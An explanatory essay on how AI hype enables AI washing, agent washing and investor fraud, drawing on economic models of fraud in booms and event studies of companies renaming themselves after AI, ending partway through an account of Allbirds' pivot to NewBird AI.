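# How AI hype opens the way to fraudulent products and feeds investment bubbles

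## What AI hype, AI washing and an investment bubble are

AI hype means public expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) that exceed what the products on sale can do at the time. Sellers and the press encourage these expectations. Hype can grow even while the technology improves quickly, because a buyer who has read about the strongest systems may assume that a much weaker product can do the same things.

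Some sellers exploit those expectations through AI washing. They overstate how much a product or company uses AI, or what its AI can do, to win customers or investors. The term copies "greenwashing", the practice of overstating how much a product or company does for the environment. According to Eric Reicin, who heads the American self-regulation body BBB National Programs, the environmentalist Jay Westerveld popularised the older term in a 1986 essay. The essay criticised hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake but neglected more substantial measures.

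It is less clear who first said "AI washing". The research and advisory firm Gartner (2017) used the term in a press release of 18 July 2017, comparing the practice with greenwashing and complaining that vendors were applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately". The trade site BigDATAwire (2017) repeated the warning eight days later. Some accounts credit the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, with defining the term in 2019, and the trademark association INTA traces it to regulators, but Gartner's earlier use makes both accounts look wrong. Somebody may have used the phrase before Gartner.

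The label "AI" is easy to stretch because it has no firm boundary. *The dangers of "AI washing"* (Axios, 2019) points out that it covers everything from modern systems that learn from data to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which were long lists of rules that people wrote by hand. A company can therefore say "we use AI" about very simple software without quite lying. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts the practice into six types, including claiming AI that does not exist, selling a service that relies on human staff as fully autonomous, and adding a token model that changes nothing. Elsayed argues that AI washing, like greenwashing, works because outsiders find the claims hard to verify.

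Some writers use "AI washing" more broadly. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of consumer reactions, also counts companies that hide their use of AI. Consumers judged those companies more harshly than companies that truthfully said they used none. Falsely boasting about AI use drew no such reaction, perhaps because people have come to expect it. In 2026 journalists also began to use the term for employers who blame AI for job cuts that have other causes, which is a separate matter from selling a product.

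### AI agents and agent washing

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by their loop of gathering context, taking an action, observing the outcome and repeating. For example, a service that handles invoices for small firms could use a simple script to copy the total from a fixed place on each page, but the script would copy the wrong text if a supplier changed its layout. An agent with the goal of clearing the month's invoices would read whatever arrived, notice that one total disagreed with the order, write to the supplier, and decide whether to pay after getting a reply.

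Beyond that, definitions differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, sets four conditions for entry instead of offering another definition. A system must work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things in the outside world as well as converse, and handle loosely worded instructions on new tasks. The second condition requires at least three uses of outside tools without step-by-step instructions. Marketing departments can use the term much more loosely. In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, observe that "agent" can mean anything from a chatbot that sends a single request to another program to a system that plans and acts across a company's software.

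Agent washing is selling a chatbot, script or older automation tool as an AI agent. Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to offer agents actually did. The estimate deserves some caution because Gartner published no method for it and sells advice to the buyers such a number would alarm, and because agents have improved a great deal since June 2025. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) was still warning buyers of supply-chain planning software about relabelled automation. It said that a truly autonomous planner would generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention, and that most products on the market did not do this.

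Knowing a product's automation rate, the share of tasks it completes without a human stepping in, would settle many arguments of this kind. The seller can know this rate, but the buyer usually has to take the seller's word for it.

### Why a demonstration settles so little

A buyer watching a demonstration sees a request go in and a result come out. The result may come from software, a worker in another building, or a recording. Researchers exploit this ambiguity in Wizard of Oz experiments, where participants believe they are dealing with an autonomous machine but a hidden person is operating it.

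Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, hired five customer-support workers to pose as a travel-booking chatbot. The workers had stock replies for common questions and a database of flights and hotels. Thirteen participants suspected they were talking to a person, mostly after a typing mistake or a slow answer, while the 140 who stayed in the analysis did not. One participant, a programmer, explained with some confidence that the bot must be parsing words and checking them against a database.

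People can also be fooled into thinking a physical robot is acting on its own. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) describes a pilot test in which people worked out that someone was controlling the robot, even when random clicks masked the real ones. The researchers then built a silent rubber remote control. One of them kept it in a pocket while looking busy or staring at a phone, and no participant suspected anything.

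A recording can also pass for an AI system, as long as nobody asks it anything unexpected. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) told participants that an autonomous AI system was working through a set of moral dilemmas with them, but an assistant was playing prerecorded messages in a synthetic voice. When the messages included a sentence or two of reasoning, they shifted people's answers almost as much as a group of six actors did by all giving the same reply on a video call.

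None of these participants had money at stake or a reason to look for a trick, and a careful buyer can do better. She can bring her own invoices, because an unexpected request exposes a recording, and send a thousand of them at three in the morning, because volume exposes hidden staff. She can also ask for the logs. But the seller usually chooses what goes into a demonstration, and slowness, which helped expose some of the fake travel bots, reveals little about an agent that may take an hour to do a job. Specialists face the same problem. Staufer and colleagues compiled their index from public information and correspondence with developers, without running tests, and found no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries.

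### From puffery to fraud

Suppose the imaginary invoice service has an automation rate of 30%, meaning that software finishes 30 invoices in every 100 and office staff do the other 70 by hand. The company could describe this in several ways.

| What the company tells people | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| "The future of bookkeeping." | Puffery, meaning vague praise that the law does not treat as a factual claim. Lawful. |
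| "Our AI agent handles your invoices." | Exaggeration. It holds for 30 invoices in 100, and many buyers will hear "nearly all". AI washing, and possibly unlawful deception. |
| "Our software completes 95% of invoices with no human help", from a manager who never checked. | A false statement of fact. Regulators, customers or investors may have a civil claim. |
| The same 95%, from a founder who knows the true rate, forges the logs and takes investors' money on the strength of them. | Fraud, which prosecutors can treat as a crime. |

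A claim stops being puffery roughly when someone could check it. Bloomberg Government, in *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*, describes how a federal court in Ohio sorted one company's statements about its lending model. Calling the model a "fairly magical thing" was puffery, but claiming a significant advantage over models that use traditional credit scores was a factual claim that investors could sue over. Claims about agents tend to be checkable. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that "assists with analysis" may be too vague to test, whereas anyone with access can compare "reviews contracts" with what the system does and how often it fails. It is still hard to predict where courts will draw the line between puffery and factual claims. Keystone describes a California ruling of August 2025 in which an investors' suit failed even though the software firm had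 stated that it already offered 14 AI features. The suit failed partly because the investors had shown neither falsity nor intent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely both to mislead consumers who act reasonably and to affect what they do (FTC, 2016). If the seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges what is reasonable from that group's point of view. The seller's intent does not matter. For shares and other investments, the parallel idea is the material misstatement, a false or misleading statement of fact that a reasonable investor would consider important. Fraud also requires that the speaker knows the claim is false, or does not care whether it is true, and makes it to get something. *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a 2026 decision by Delaware's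 business court under which fraud can include falsely presenting an AI system as a functioning product to attract investment.

The table doesn't distinguish overpromising on a working product from selling a product that doesn't exist. The invoice service does process its customers' invoices, and 30% automation might be worth paying for. A company with no software at all could print the same brochure. A count of "AI washing" that includes both kinds of company is a poor measure of outright fraud.

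### How a story becomes money

A startup raises money based on its story by selling shares in funding rounds every year or two. The buyers are mostly professional investors, such as venture capital funds, who negotiate the price with the startup. If a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of the company, the whole company is worth $100 million on paper, even if it has hardly any revenue. No public market tests that figure, so the fund's beliefs about the product affect the price almost directly.

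The AI label seems to help startups raise money. A 2019 analysis by the London investment firm MMC Ventures, reported in the Taipei Times (2021), found that AI companies attracted as much as 50% more funding than other software companies. It also found no evidence of AI in the products of 40% of Europe's purported AI startups. The label may not explain the whole difference in funding, since the other 60% may have been better businesses. But a founder who falsely claims to use AI might still hope to raise more money by doing so.

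When the share price of a listed company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, jumps, its existing owners get richer but the company itself receives nothing. To raise cash, it must issue new shares. A company that needs $20 million must sell ten million new shares at $2 each, but only two and a half million at $8, so a higher price lets it raise the same money by selling a much smaller stake. Executives can also sell shares they own. The buyers may include retail investors, who are individuals investing their own money.

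Economists measure the effect of an announcement on a share by its abnormal return, the part of the price change that the wider market's movement does not explain. If a share rises 12% on a day when the market's movement explains 2%, the abnormal return is 10%. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese listed companies, found positive abnormal returns for three to six months after disclosure among firms that talked about AI more than they invested in it. Economists call it catering when a company changes its name, story or policy to match what investors currently overpay for.

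Customers can also supply the money, by paying for a product that the seller hasn't finished. They put down a deposit on a device, buy a year's subscription, or commission an app that the seller promises to build with AI. They get no shares and no part of any profit, and if things go badly they may have to seek a refund from a company that has already spent the money. Their payments also help the seller raise money in other ways, because a founder can show investors the sales as evidence that the product works, although they are evidence only that people paid for it.

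### Why a bubble can form around something that works

An investment bubble is a period in which prices rise well above what the assets' earnings could reasonably be expected to justify, and stay there because buyers hope to sell at a higher price. If a share will pay its owner $10 a year indefinitely and investors want a return of 10% a year, the share is worth $100 to them. If people pay $300 because they expect to sell at $400, there is a bubble, even if the product that earns the $10 works perfectly. Profits can also disappoint when a product succeeds, since competition may force companies to lower their prices, so that most of the benefit goes to customers. The internet did change commerce, but the dot-com boom of the late 1990s still ended in a crash.

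Bubbles and fraud can each occur without the other. High prices alone do not prove that there is a bubble. A share with a one in ten chance of being worth $1,000, and otherwise worth nothing, is fairly priced at around $100, even though its owner will lose everything nine times out of ten. This is why people usually agree that there was a bubble only after prices have collapsed, and why some economists, most prominently the Nobel laureate Eugene Fama, doubt that anyone can identify one beforehand.

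### The argument in four links

The claim that AI hype opens the way to fraudulent products and feeds bubbles is really a chain of smaller claims:

1. Hype lowers checking. Investors and buyers who expect AI to change everything look less hard at any particular product, even though AI products are difficult to check in the first place.
2. Lower checking lets false products in. Sellers who would have failed an inspection, or never tried, find that they can raise money and make sales.
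3. Money follows the story. Funding, share prices and orders respond to what companies say about AI, at least for a while, whether or not the product matches.
4. Buyers, investors and research pay for it. Customers lose what they paid, investors lose when prices fall, and AI companies absorb money or people that would otherwise have gone to research, an effect economists call crowding out.

Any of these links can hold without the others. If investors drawn by the hype mainly fund companies whose products work, the result may be a bubble with very little fraud. If sophisticated funds bear most of the losses, the harm to ordinary people is smaller than the total losses suggest. The research part of the fourth link is probably the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe where the money would have gone without an AI boom.

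## Why fraud grows when expectations are high: the economic theory

Economists have studied the first two steps of that argument since 1970, mostly in models of used cars, job applicants and telecoms firms. These models apply fairly well to AI products because there, too, the seller knows what the product can do and the buyer has to guess.

### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), imagined a market for used cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so if everyone could see quality, plenty of cars would change hands. But buyers can't see it, so all cars sell at a single price. If that price is 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them. The cars left on sale have an average quality of 0.5, so the average one is worth only 0.75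 to a buyer, who won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.6, more owners withdraw, and the average car on sale is worth only 0.45 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades.

Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes the honest business that never takes place as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. Guarantees, brand names and licences all reduce the problem. An invoice service could offer a kind of guarantee by charging only for the invoices its software finishes without human help, although the customer would still need a way to check the count.

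On its own, the lemons model fits an AI boom badly, because it explains why a market shrinks, whereas AI companies have been raising a great deal of money. The difference is probably in what buyers believe. Akerlof's buyers can't judge a particular car, but they know the average quality of the cars on sale, and they value a car at 1.5 times its quality. Suppose enthusiastic articles have convinced them that the average quality of cars selling at a price of 1 is 0.8, when it is really 0.5. They expect a car worth 1.2, pay 1, and on average get one worth 0.75. Cars keep selling, even though buyers lose a quarter of what they spend.

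### Signals that weak firms can copy

A good seller can try to stand out. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. Some workers produce 2 for an employer and others produce 1, and the employer can't tell them apart. The more productive workers find studying easier, so a given amount of education costs them half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, so she doesn't get it. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with it, so he does. The employers' rule therefore identifies the more productive workers correctly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

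This depends on the signal costing more for less productive workers. If they could also get the diploma for 0.75, everyone would have one and employers would learn nothing from it.

A product demonstration is a useful signal only if it is hard to stage without a product, and hidden staff make it easy to stage. According to Nisli in a piece for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges that the founder of the shopping app Nate had engineers process orders by hand while investors watched. A six-month trial on the customer's own data would be a better signal, because it would cost a sound vendor fairly little and would probably expose a fake.

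Spence's model covers people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, which describes first-time founders quite well. It also assumes that all buyers are equally uninformed. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, relaxed that assumption and found that some of the best workers skip the signal and go to better-informed employers, who profit from knowing more. If the same holds for startups, specialist funds may invest in some of the best AI companies without those companies doing much to signal their quality, leaving other investors to choose from the rest.

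### When a check is worth its price

Buyers can also pay to check a seller's claims. In private fundraising they more or less have to, because the SEC does not routinely review the material that startups show to professional investors, as Nisli explains.

Suppose an investor is about to put $10 million into a startup with an impressive demonstration. If the startup is a fake, she will lose everything, but for $200,000 she can send in engineers who always recognise a fake. If 1% of such startups are fakes, the check saves her $100,000 on average, so it isn't worth buying, but at 5% it saves her $500,000 and is worth buying. She breaks even at 2%, which is the cost of the check divided by the loss it prevents.

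Now suppose that other funds are bidding. The check takes two weeks, and the founder may sign with somebody else in the meantime. If a sound deal would earn the investor $5 million and the delay loses her one deal in ten, the expected cost of waiting is $500,000. Checking now costs $700,000 in all, and it pays only if more than 7% of applicants are fakes. (Strictly, she loses nothing when the deal that gets away was a fake, which brings the threshold down to about 6.7%.)

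A founder with no product can make the same calculation. If investors think that 4% of startups like hers are fakes, they will check hers in a calm market and turn her down. In a crowded market they will skip the check, so she may as well try. Investors may know that some of their companies are fakes and still be right to skip the check. Hype lowers the share of fakes that investors expect and increases what they stand to lose by being slow.

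The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If the engineers catch only half of the fakes, the thresholds double, from 2% to 4% and from 7% to 14%. If five funds each stake $2 million in the round and pay for their own checks, the threshold is 10% even in the calm market. The funds could share one check, but each may assume that another has done it. The investor here cares only about average returns, and one who feared a large loss would check at a lower rate of fraud. For somebody investing only $500, a check that takes $100 worth of time is worthwhile only if more than one offer in five is fake.

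### Five levels of optimism

Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, built this calculation into a model of a whole market. Firms are either sound or weak, and weak firms lose their investors' money on average. Managers know which kind they run, but all of them want funding because they enjoy the benefits of running a funded company. Each firm puts out a free report that looks good or bad. Sound firms are more likely to look good, but the manager of a weak firm can fake the report to improve her chances. After seeing the report, an investor funds the firm, pays to have it checked, or walks away.

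The outcome depends on how many weak firms investors expect. The table uses the $700,000 check and the $10 million stake. It assumes that sound firms look good 80% of the time, and that weak firms look good 20% of the time if honest and 60% if fraudulent.

| Share of weak firms that investors expect | Firms that look good | Firms that look bad | Weak firms' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 23% | Investors check or refuse them all | Investors check or refuse them all | None fake |
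| 9% to 23% | Investors check some and fund the rest | Investors check or refuse them all | Some fake |
| 4% to 9% | Investors fund them all unchecked | Investors check or refuse them all | All fake |
| 2% to 4% | Investors fund them all unchecked | Investors check some and fund the rest | Some fake |
| Below 2% | Investors fund them all unchecked | Investors fund them all unchecked | None fake |

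Founders gain most from faking when investors fund firms with good reports without checking them, but still reject firms with bad reports. If investors checked every firm, faking wouldn't work, and if they funded every firm, it would be unnecessary. Suppose running a funded startup is worth $2 million to a founder. Faking raises her chance of looking good by 40 percentage points, which is worth $800,000 if investors fund every firm that looks good. If the effort and the risk of punishment cost her $500,000, she fakes. If investors checked half of the firms that look good, the gain would fall to $400,000 and she wouldn't.

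Fraud in this example is most common when investors expect about nine firms in ten to be sound, so it is associated with good times. This pattern depends on investors being able to afford checks. If nobody could check, every weak firm would fake in a much gloomier market, where investors expected only six to eight firms in ten to be sound. Cheaper checks can even increase fraud. In the fourth row, investors check only firms that look bad, so a weak firm fakes its report to avoid being checked. Better public information can also increase fraud, because a firm gains more by faking a report that investors trust more. Povel and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules reduce fraud only if they make faking harder. An official score for AI agents would presumably have the same problem if vendors could train for the test.

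Sound firms may exaggerate as well, but they do it in poor times, to get investors to look at them at all. Povel and colleagues argue that investors have little reason to mind. Such exaggeration seems closer to overpromising by a firm with a working product than to selling a fake.

### Why the fraud comes to light late

If investors always knew the true share of weak firms, fraud would be limited. In every row of the table, at most 7% of the good-looking firms that investors fund without checking are weak, because above that level checking is worth its cost. Large losses occur only when investors misjudge the state of the market, and the end of a boom is a likely time for that mistake.

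Suppose that after several good years investors expect 5% of startups to be weak, but the true share has risen to 25%. All the weak firms commit fraud to look good, because investors are funding every firm that does. Out of 100 applicants, investors expect to fund 79 firms, 3 of them weak. They fund 75, 15 of them weak, and lose $150 million instead of the $30 million they expected. The public reports give them little warning, since 75 good-looking firms is close to the expected 79, so they discover the problem only when the cash doesn't arrive.

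According to Povel and colleagues, even people who commit fraud are surprised by how widespread it is, because each knows only about her own firm. A founder who sees rivals announce excellent results may not realise that they are faking too, and may feel pressure to match them. Povel and colleagues suspect that this happened to the rivals of WorldCom, the American telecoms company whose false accounts came to light after the 1990s boom.

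### A test on newly listed companies

The model seems to fit the late 1990s. Telecoms firms such as WorldCom, Qwest and Global Crossing faced accusations of false or misleading accounting. Few internet firms did, although investors were even keener on the internet. Povel and colleagues suggest that internet firms were at or near the bottom row of the table, where nobody needs to lie. But they knew about this contrast when they wrote the paper, so it is weak evidence for their model.

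Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, ran a more systematic test on companies that had recently listed in the United States. The sample covered listings between 1995 and 2005, according to a summary from their university, the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013). The likelihood of fraud rose with investors' optimism about a company's industry, but fell where optimism was extremely high. Winton, who also co-wrote the original model, explained the drop: "If investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud." Many companies in those years went public without any revenue, and some without a business plan.

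The pattern seemed to result from how closely investors monitored companies, as in the model, and from executive pay tied to short-term results, which also varied with optimism.

This evidence is decent but has some gaps. The sample covers one great boom and its aftermath, so the finding about extreme optimism probably depends heavily on the dot-com years. Researchers can also observe only the fraud that somebody uncovered. A bankrupt internet firm had few profits to falsify and little money worth suing for, so the drop in detected fraud at the highest levels of optimism may partly reflect fraud that nobody pursued.

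If the pattern holds for AI, fraud may not peak when excitement does. A founder who can raise $10 million by saying she plans to build an AI agent has no reason to fake an automation rate. The temptation to fake one grows when investors start asking for numbers but still don't check them.

### Managers, short sellers and swindlers

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) explains why managers might exaggerate even if nobody believes them. Investors estimate future profits from current ones, so a manager who cares about today's share price can raise current profits by giving up larger profits later, for instance by offering steep discounts to bring sales forward. Investors know this and mark down every company's figures. A manager who doesn't inflate her profits gets the same markdown, which makes her company look worse than it is. So all the managers inflate their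 profits, even though investors aren't fooled. A software company that rushes out a half-finished agent before its quarterly results may be in this position. Stein's managers distort their business without necessarily lying about it, so their behavior is closer to overpromising than to fraud.

Sceptics often can't correct the price of an overvalued company by betting against it, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). A fund that thinks a $30 share is worth $10 can borrow the share, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less. If the price goes to $60 first, the fund is down $30 a share. Its clients can't tell whether the manager is early or wrong, so they take their money out, and the fund has to close the bet at a loss. A manager who foresees this bets less in the first place. Sceptics generally can't borrow shares in startups that haven't listed,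 so they can only stay away, and the most optimistic investors set the price.

Older accounts put more weight on mood. In Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), a boom starts with a real change in the prospects for profit, credit expands, and people who have watched others get rich want to join in. Swindlers meet this demand, and the crash exposes them because their schemes depended on new money. John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The Great Crash, 1929* (1955), coined the word "bezzle" for the stock of embezzled money that its owners haven't yet missed. It grows in good times, when people are trusting, and shrinks in bad times, when auditors are thorough. Until the theft is discovered, the victim doesn't feel poorer even though the thief is already richer. An investor in a fake AI company is much like that victim while she still values her shares at the price of the last funding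 round.

Povel and colleagues say that waves of optimism would strengthen the effects they describe, but that the pattern would appear even without such optimism. The two theories differ at the top of a boom. If carelessness were the only cause, fraud should be worst when enthusiasm is greatest, but Wang and colleagues found that it fell then. Kindleberger's explanation of swindlers may still fit sales to the public, where a stranger is selling an "AI trading" scheme to people who would never read a company's accounts.

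Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) offer a rival explanation, in which regulators and firms respond to each other. In their model, new rules deter the worst offenders for a while, but when regulators concentrate resources on those firms, others become bolder. Firms end up cheating at the same time, so fraud comes in waves. The paper reports some evidence for this. If it is right, part of what looks like an effect of optimism is a result of earlier crackdowns.

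### The case for high prices

High prices can do some good. *Asset Bubbles and Credit Constraints* (Miao and Wang, 2018) models firms that have good projects but can't borrow enough to pay for them. An earlier draft, *Bubbles and Credit Constraints* (Miao and Wang, 2011), describes the mechanism. Lenders accept a firm's market value as security, so a firm that can borrow half its value can borrow $50 million when the market values it at $100 million and $80 million when the market values it at $160 million. The extra $30 million pays for more investment, which makes the firm more valuable, so the higher valuation becomes partly justified. If investors lose their optimism, borrowing collapses and a recession follows.

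This may not apply well to AI startups, because they raise money mainly by selling shares. According to the 2011 draft, share prices and credit rose together in the United States from 2003, but not in the 1990s. The internet boom, the obvious precedent, therefore doesn't seem to have worked this way.

Economists disagree about whether Miao and Wang have described a bubble. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Rational Bubbles*, define a bubble as the part of a price that exceeds the present value of all future dividends. In an economy without economy-wide shocks, one can test for a bubble by dividing each future year's dividend by that year's price and adding up the results. If the total is finite, the price contains a bubble. A share that always costs $100 and pays $10 a year adds 0.1 every year for ever, so the total has no limit and there is no bubble. Applying this kind of test, Hirano and Toda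 proved that share prices in the Miao–Wang model contain no bubble. Toda (2024), in *Nonexistence of Rational Bubbles in Miao and Wang (2018)*, explains that the model has a high price and a low price, that expectations determine which one occurs, and that both reflect dividends.

Miao and Wang replied in 2025, and the argument continues. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several AI models whether the 2018 model contains a bubble. ChatGPT and Claude both answered that it has none in the standard sense, though Claude added that reasonable people disagree about the broader use of the word. The label matters less here than the mechanism. All the firms in Miao and Wang's model are honest, so it does not show how much of the extra credit would reach fraudulent ones.

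Optimism can also be reasonable when a technology's prospects are uncertain. Suppose a company's profits are equally likely to stay flat or to grow by 20% a year. After ten years they will be either unchanged or 6.2 times as large, an average of 3.6 times. Profits certain to grow by 10% a year would be only 2.6 times as large. Uncertainty about growth therefore raises a company's fair price. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi applied this argument to the technology shares of the late 1990s. Half of such companies would then disappoint investors even if nobody lied. Povel and colleagues cite a related model by Persons and Warther (1997), in which firms adopt a financial innovation after watching how earlier adopters fared. In that model, the last firms to adopt always lose money, although adopting was reasonable given what they knew.

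### Evidence that would count against each theory

In most of these accounts, fraud comes to light in the bust, so a wave of scandals after a crash doesn't show which one is right. It is more useful to know when each fraud began and what investors believed at the time.

| Theory | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Hidden quality drives out good sellers | Buyers who know that fakes are common pay as much for unguaranteed AI products as for guaranteed ones |
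| Signals work only if weak firms can't copy them cheaply | Staged demonstrations predict later performance as well as long customer trials do |
| Optimistic investors stop checking | Investors check good-looking firms just as carefully in booms, or fraud keeps rising at the most extreme levels of optimism |
| Short-term incentives encourage exaggeration | Managers who gain nothing from today's share price exaggerate as much as those who do |
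| Sceptics can't correct prices | Overpricing lasts as long in shares that are easy to bet against as in shares that are hard to borrow |
| Careless enthusiasm invites swindles | As many frauds begin in slumps as in booms |
| High valuations ease credit | Firms short of finance borrow and invest no more when their valuations rise |
| Optimism is a fair bet | Across many technology booms, investors who buy a broad spread of companies still do badly, with too few big winners to cover the losers |

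## What share prices do when companies rename themselves or talk up AI

If investors pay for a company's story without checking its product, its share price should rise when only the story changes. Listed companies sometimes come close to testing this by adding a fashionable word to their names. Finance researchers measured the results during the dotcom boom, and they now have dozens of AI name changes to study. Other researchers compare what managers say about AI with the people their companies hire and the patents they file.

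### How an event study works

The standard way to measure how an announcement affects a share price is an event study. Researchers estimate how the share tends to move with the market, usually from the previous year's trading, and use this to predict its change on the day of the announcement. The actual change minus the predicted change is the abnormal return. Suppose a shoelace maker's share normally rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%. On the day the company announces a new name, the market rises 1% and the share rises 20%, so the abnormal return is 18.5%. The next day the market falls 2%, which predicts a fall of 3%, but the share falls 5%, so the abnormal return is −2%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is the sum, 16.5%.

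One company's result means little. If its share price often moves 5% in a day for no visible reason, it can easily rise or fall 16% over ten trading days. Averaging over 95 companies reduces that noise to less than 2%, but the averaging is less reliable if all of them made their announcements during the same boom.

An event study measures a change in investors' opinions but can't show whether the new opinion is right. It also can't separate the effects of news announced together, and a company that renames itself usually announces a new line of business on the same day. In very small companies the share price itself is unreliable, because few shares may trade at that price and selling a large holding would push it down.

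Abnormal returns are also harder to measure over long windows. Over months, researchers often use the buy-and-hold abnormal return, which is what an investor would have earned by buying the share and keeping it, minus what the market earned. If the researcher's predicted return is wrong by 0.03% a day, the error is about 0.1% over three days, which rarely matters, but 7.5% over 250 trading days, or roughly a year. Findings about the days around an announcement are therefore much firmer than findings about the following year, when overpayment would show.

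### A new name and a higher price

Companies were renaming themselves after the latest technology long before the internet. Lamont, in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, quotes an account of the "tronics boom" of about 1960, when American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door, became Space-Tone and offered its shares to the public at $2. Within a few weeks they cost $14. (Owen Lamont manages money at Acadian Asset Management and used to teach finance.)

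The best-known study of the practice is *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), in which Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined 95 companies that took dotcom names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares had cumulative abnormal returns of about 74%. Those with little connection to the internet gained about as much as real internet businesses.

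Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gains faded afterwards. That is some evidence against the view that investors were simply fooled, but internet shares in general kept climbing until March 2000, and a renamed company could stay overpriced for as long as the others did. After the crash, Cooper and a different group of colleagues (2005) found abnormal returns of about 64% over 60 days for companies that took the dotcom out of their names. Since adding the word had raised prices during the boom, its value seems to have depended on fashion. Almost all of the 95 companies in the first study traded over the counter, outside the main exchanges, so the finding may not extend to large companies.

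Blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind bitcoin, produced the next wave of name changes. Lamont cites a 2020 study by Akyildirim and colleagues that found 31 such renames between 2015 and 2019. A famous example is Long Island Iced Tea, a Nasdaq-listed drinks company that became Long Blockchain in December 2017. Lamont says the shares rose almost 300%. According to Reuters' *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026), they nearly tripled, a rise of almost 200%, while Wahba (2026), in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, gives 500%. The figures presumably differ because each writer measured at a different moment, which is a good reason to compare price changes over a fixed window instead of relying on headline figures. Nasdaq later delisted the company, which sold its drinks business in 2019. Bioptix, a maker of diagnostic equipment that became Riot Blockchain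 in October 2017, did better. Its shares ended 2017 up more than 730%, and it still operates as Riot Platforms.

Shares also jump when a company has done nothing at all, which Lamont offers as evidence that these investors were not reacting sensibly to news about future profits. When quantum computing became fashionable in late 2024, investors bid up several companies that had "quantum" in their names but no involvement in quantum computing. The shares of Greenland Technologies, a machinery company based in New Jersey, swung in 2025 and again in 2026 on news about the territory of Greenland. No plan or acquisition came with those moves, so they are hard to explain except by name confusion. They show that some buyers act on the word alone, though not how many buyers of a renamed company do.

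Lamont found 33 AI-themed renames on the main American exchanges between the start of 2023 and April 2026: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in 2026. Several of these companies had also followed the previous fashion in names, which looks a lot like catering to investors. The NFT Gaming Co became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI.

Most of the 33 were tiny, and Lamont knows of no spectacular price rise at the ones he lists from before April 2026. That counts against the idea that the letters "AI" alone are enough to push up a share price. Reuters describes one of the companies, the Singing Machine Company, which sold karaoke products. In September 2024 it announced that it had bought an AI logistics company and become Algorhythm Holdings. Its shares had risen 42% in August but fell 37% in September, leaving them about 10% down over the two months. They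 also fell over 2024 and 2025 as a whole.

Farran (2026), in *AI Rebrands*, counted 28 American-listed companies that had renamed themselves or moved towards AI since 2023. At their peaks they were worth a combined $8.7 billion (106%) more than in the week before the change. By July 2026 together they had lost more than half of that gain, and seven were worth less than before the change.

The reversal is partly a result of Farran measuring from the peak, since any share that rises and then falls will be below its peak. The figures don't subtract the market's rise, so they aren't abnormal returns, and a company's total value also grows when it sells new shares. Presumably 21 of the 28 companies were still worth at least as much as at the start. The 28 had an average starting value of about $290 million, so some must have been much larger than Lamont's typical case.

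Some of the larger ones have changed their business as well as how they describe it. Farran's example is Cipher Digital, a former bitcoin miner that now provides infrastructure for AI. Miners can convert the large buildings full of computers that they already run. Reuters also includes CoreWeave, which began by mining the cryptocurrency ethereum and listed its shares in 2025 as a cloud-computing company worth $23 billion.

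### Allbirds, NewBird AI and Smartbird

Allbirds, which made wool sneakers, went public in 2021 valued at $4.1 billion. In March 2026 it agreed to sell the brand and the rest of the shoe business for $39 million. A company in that position usually leaves the stock exchange and pays out whatever is left, as Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* explains. On 15 April Allbirds announced instead that it would become NewBird AI. It had arranged $50 million in financing from an investor it didn't name, and planned to buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. According to Wahba, it had never offered an AI product and had no data-centre experience. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair called the $50 million "a drop in the bucket" for that business.

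The shares rose 582% in a day. Lamont puts the company's market value at $22 million before the announcement and $148 million after it, which is about $2.50 and $17 a share. Myseum, a social media company with annual revenue of $550 (not $550 million), announced the same afternoon that it would become Myseum.AI. Lamont reports that its shares rose 129%, while Reuters reports a rise of almost 150%.

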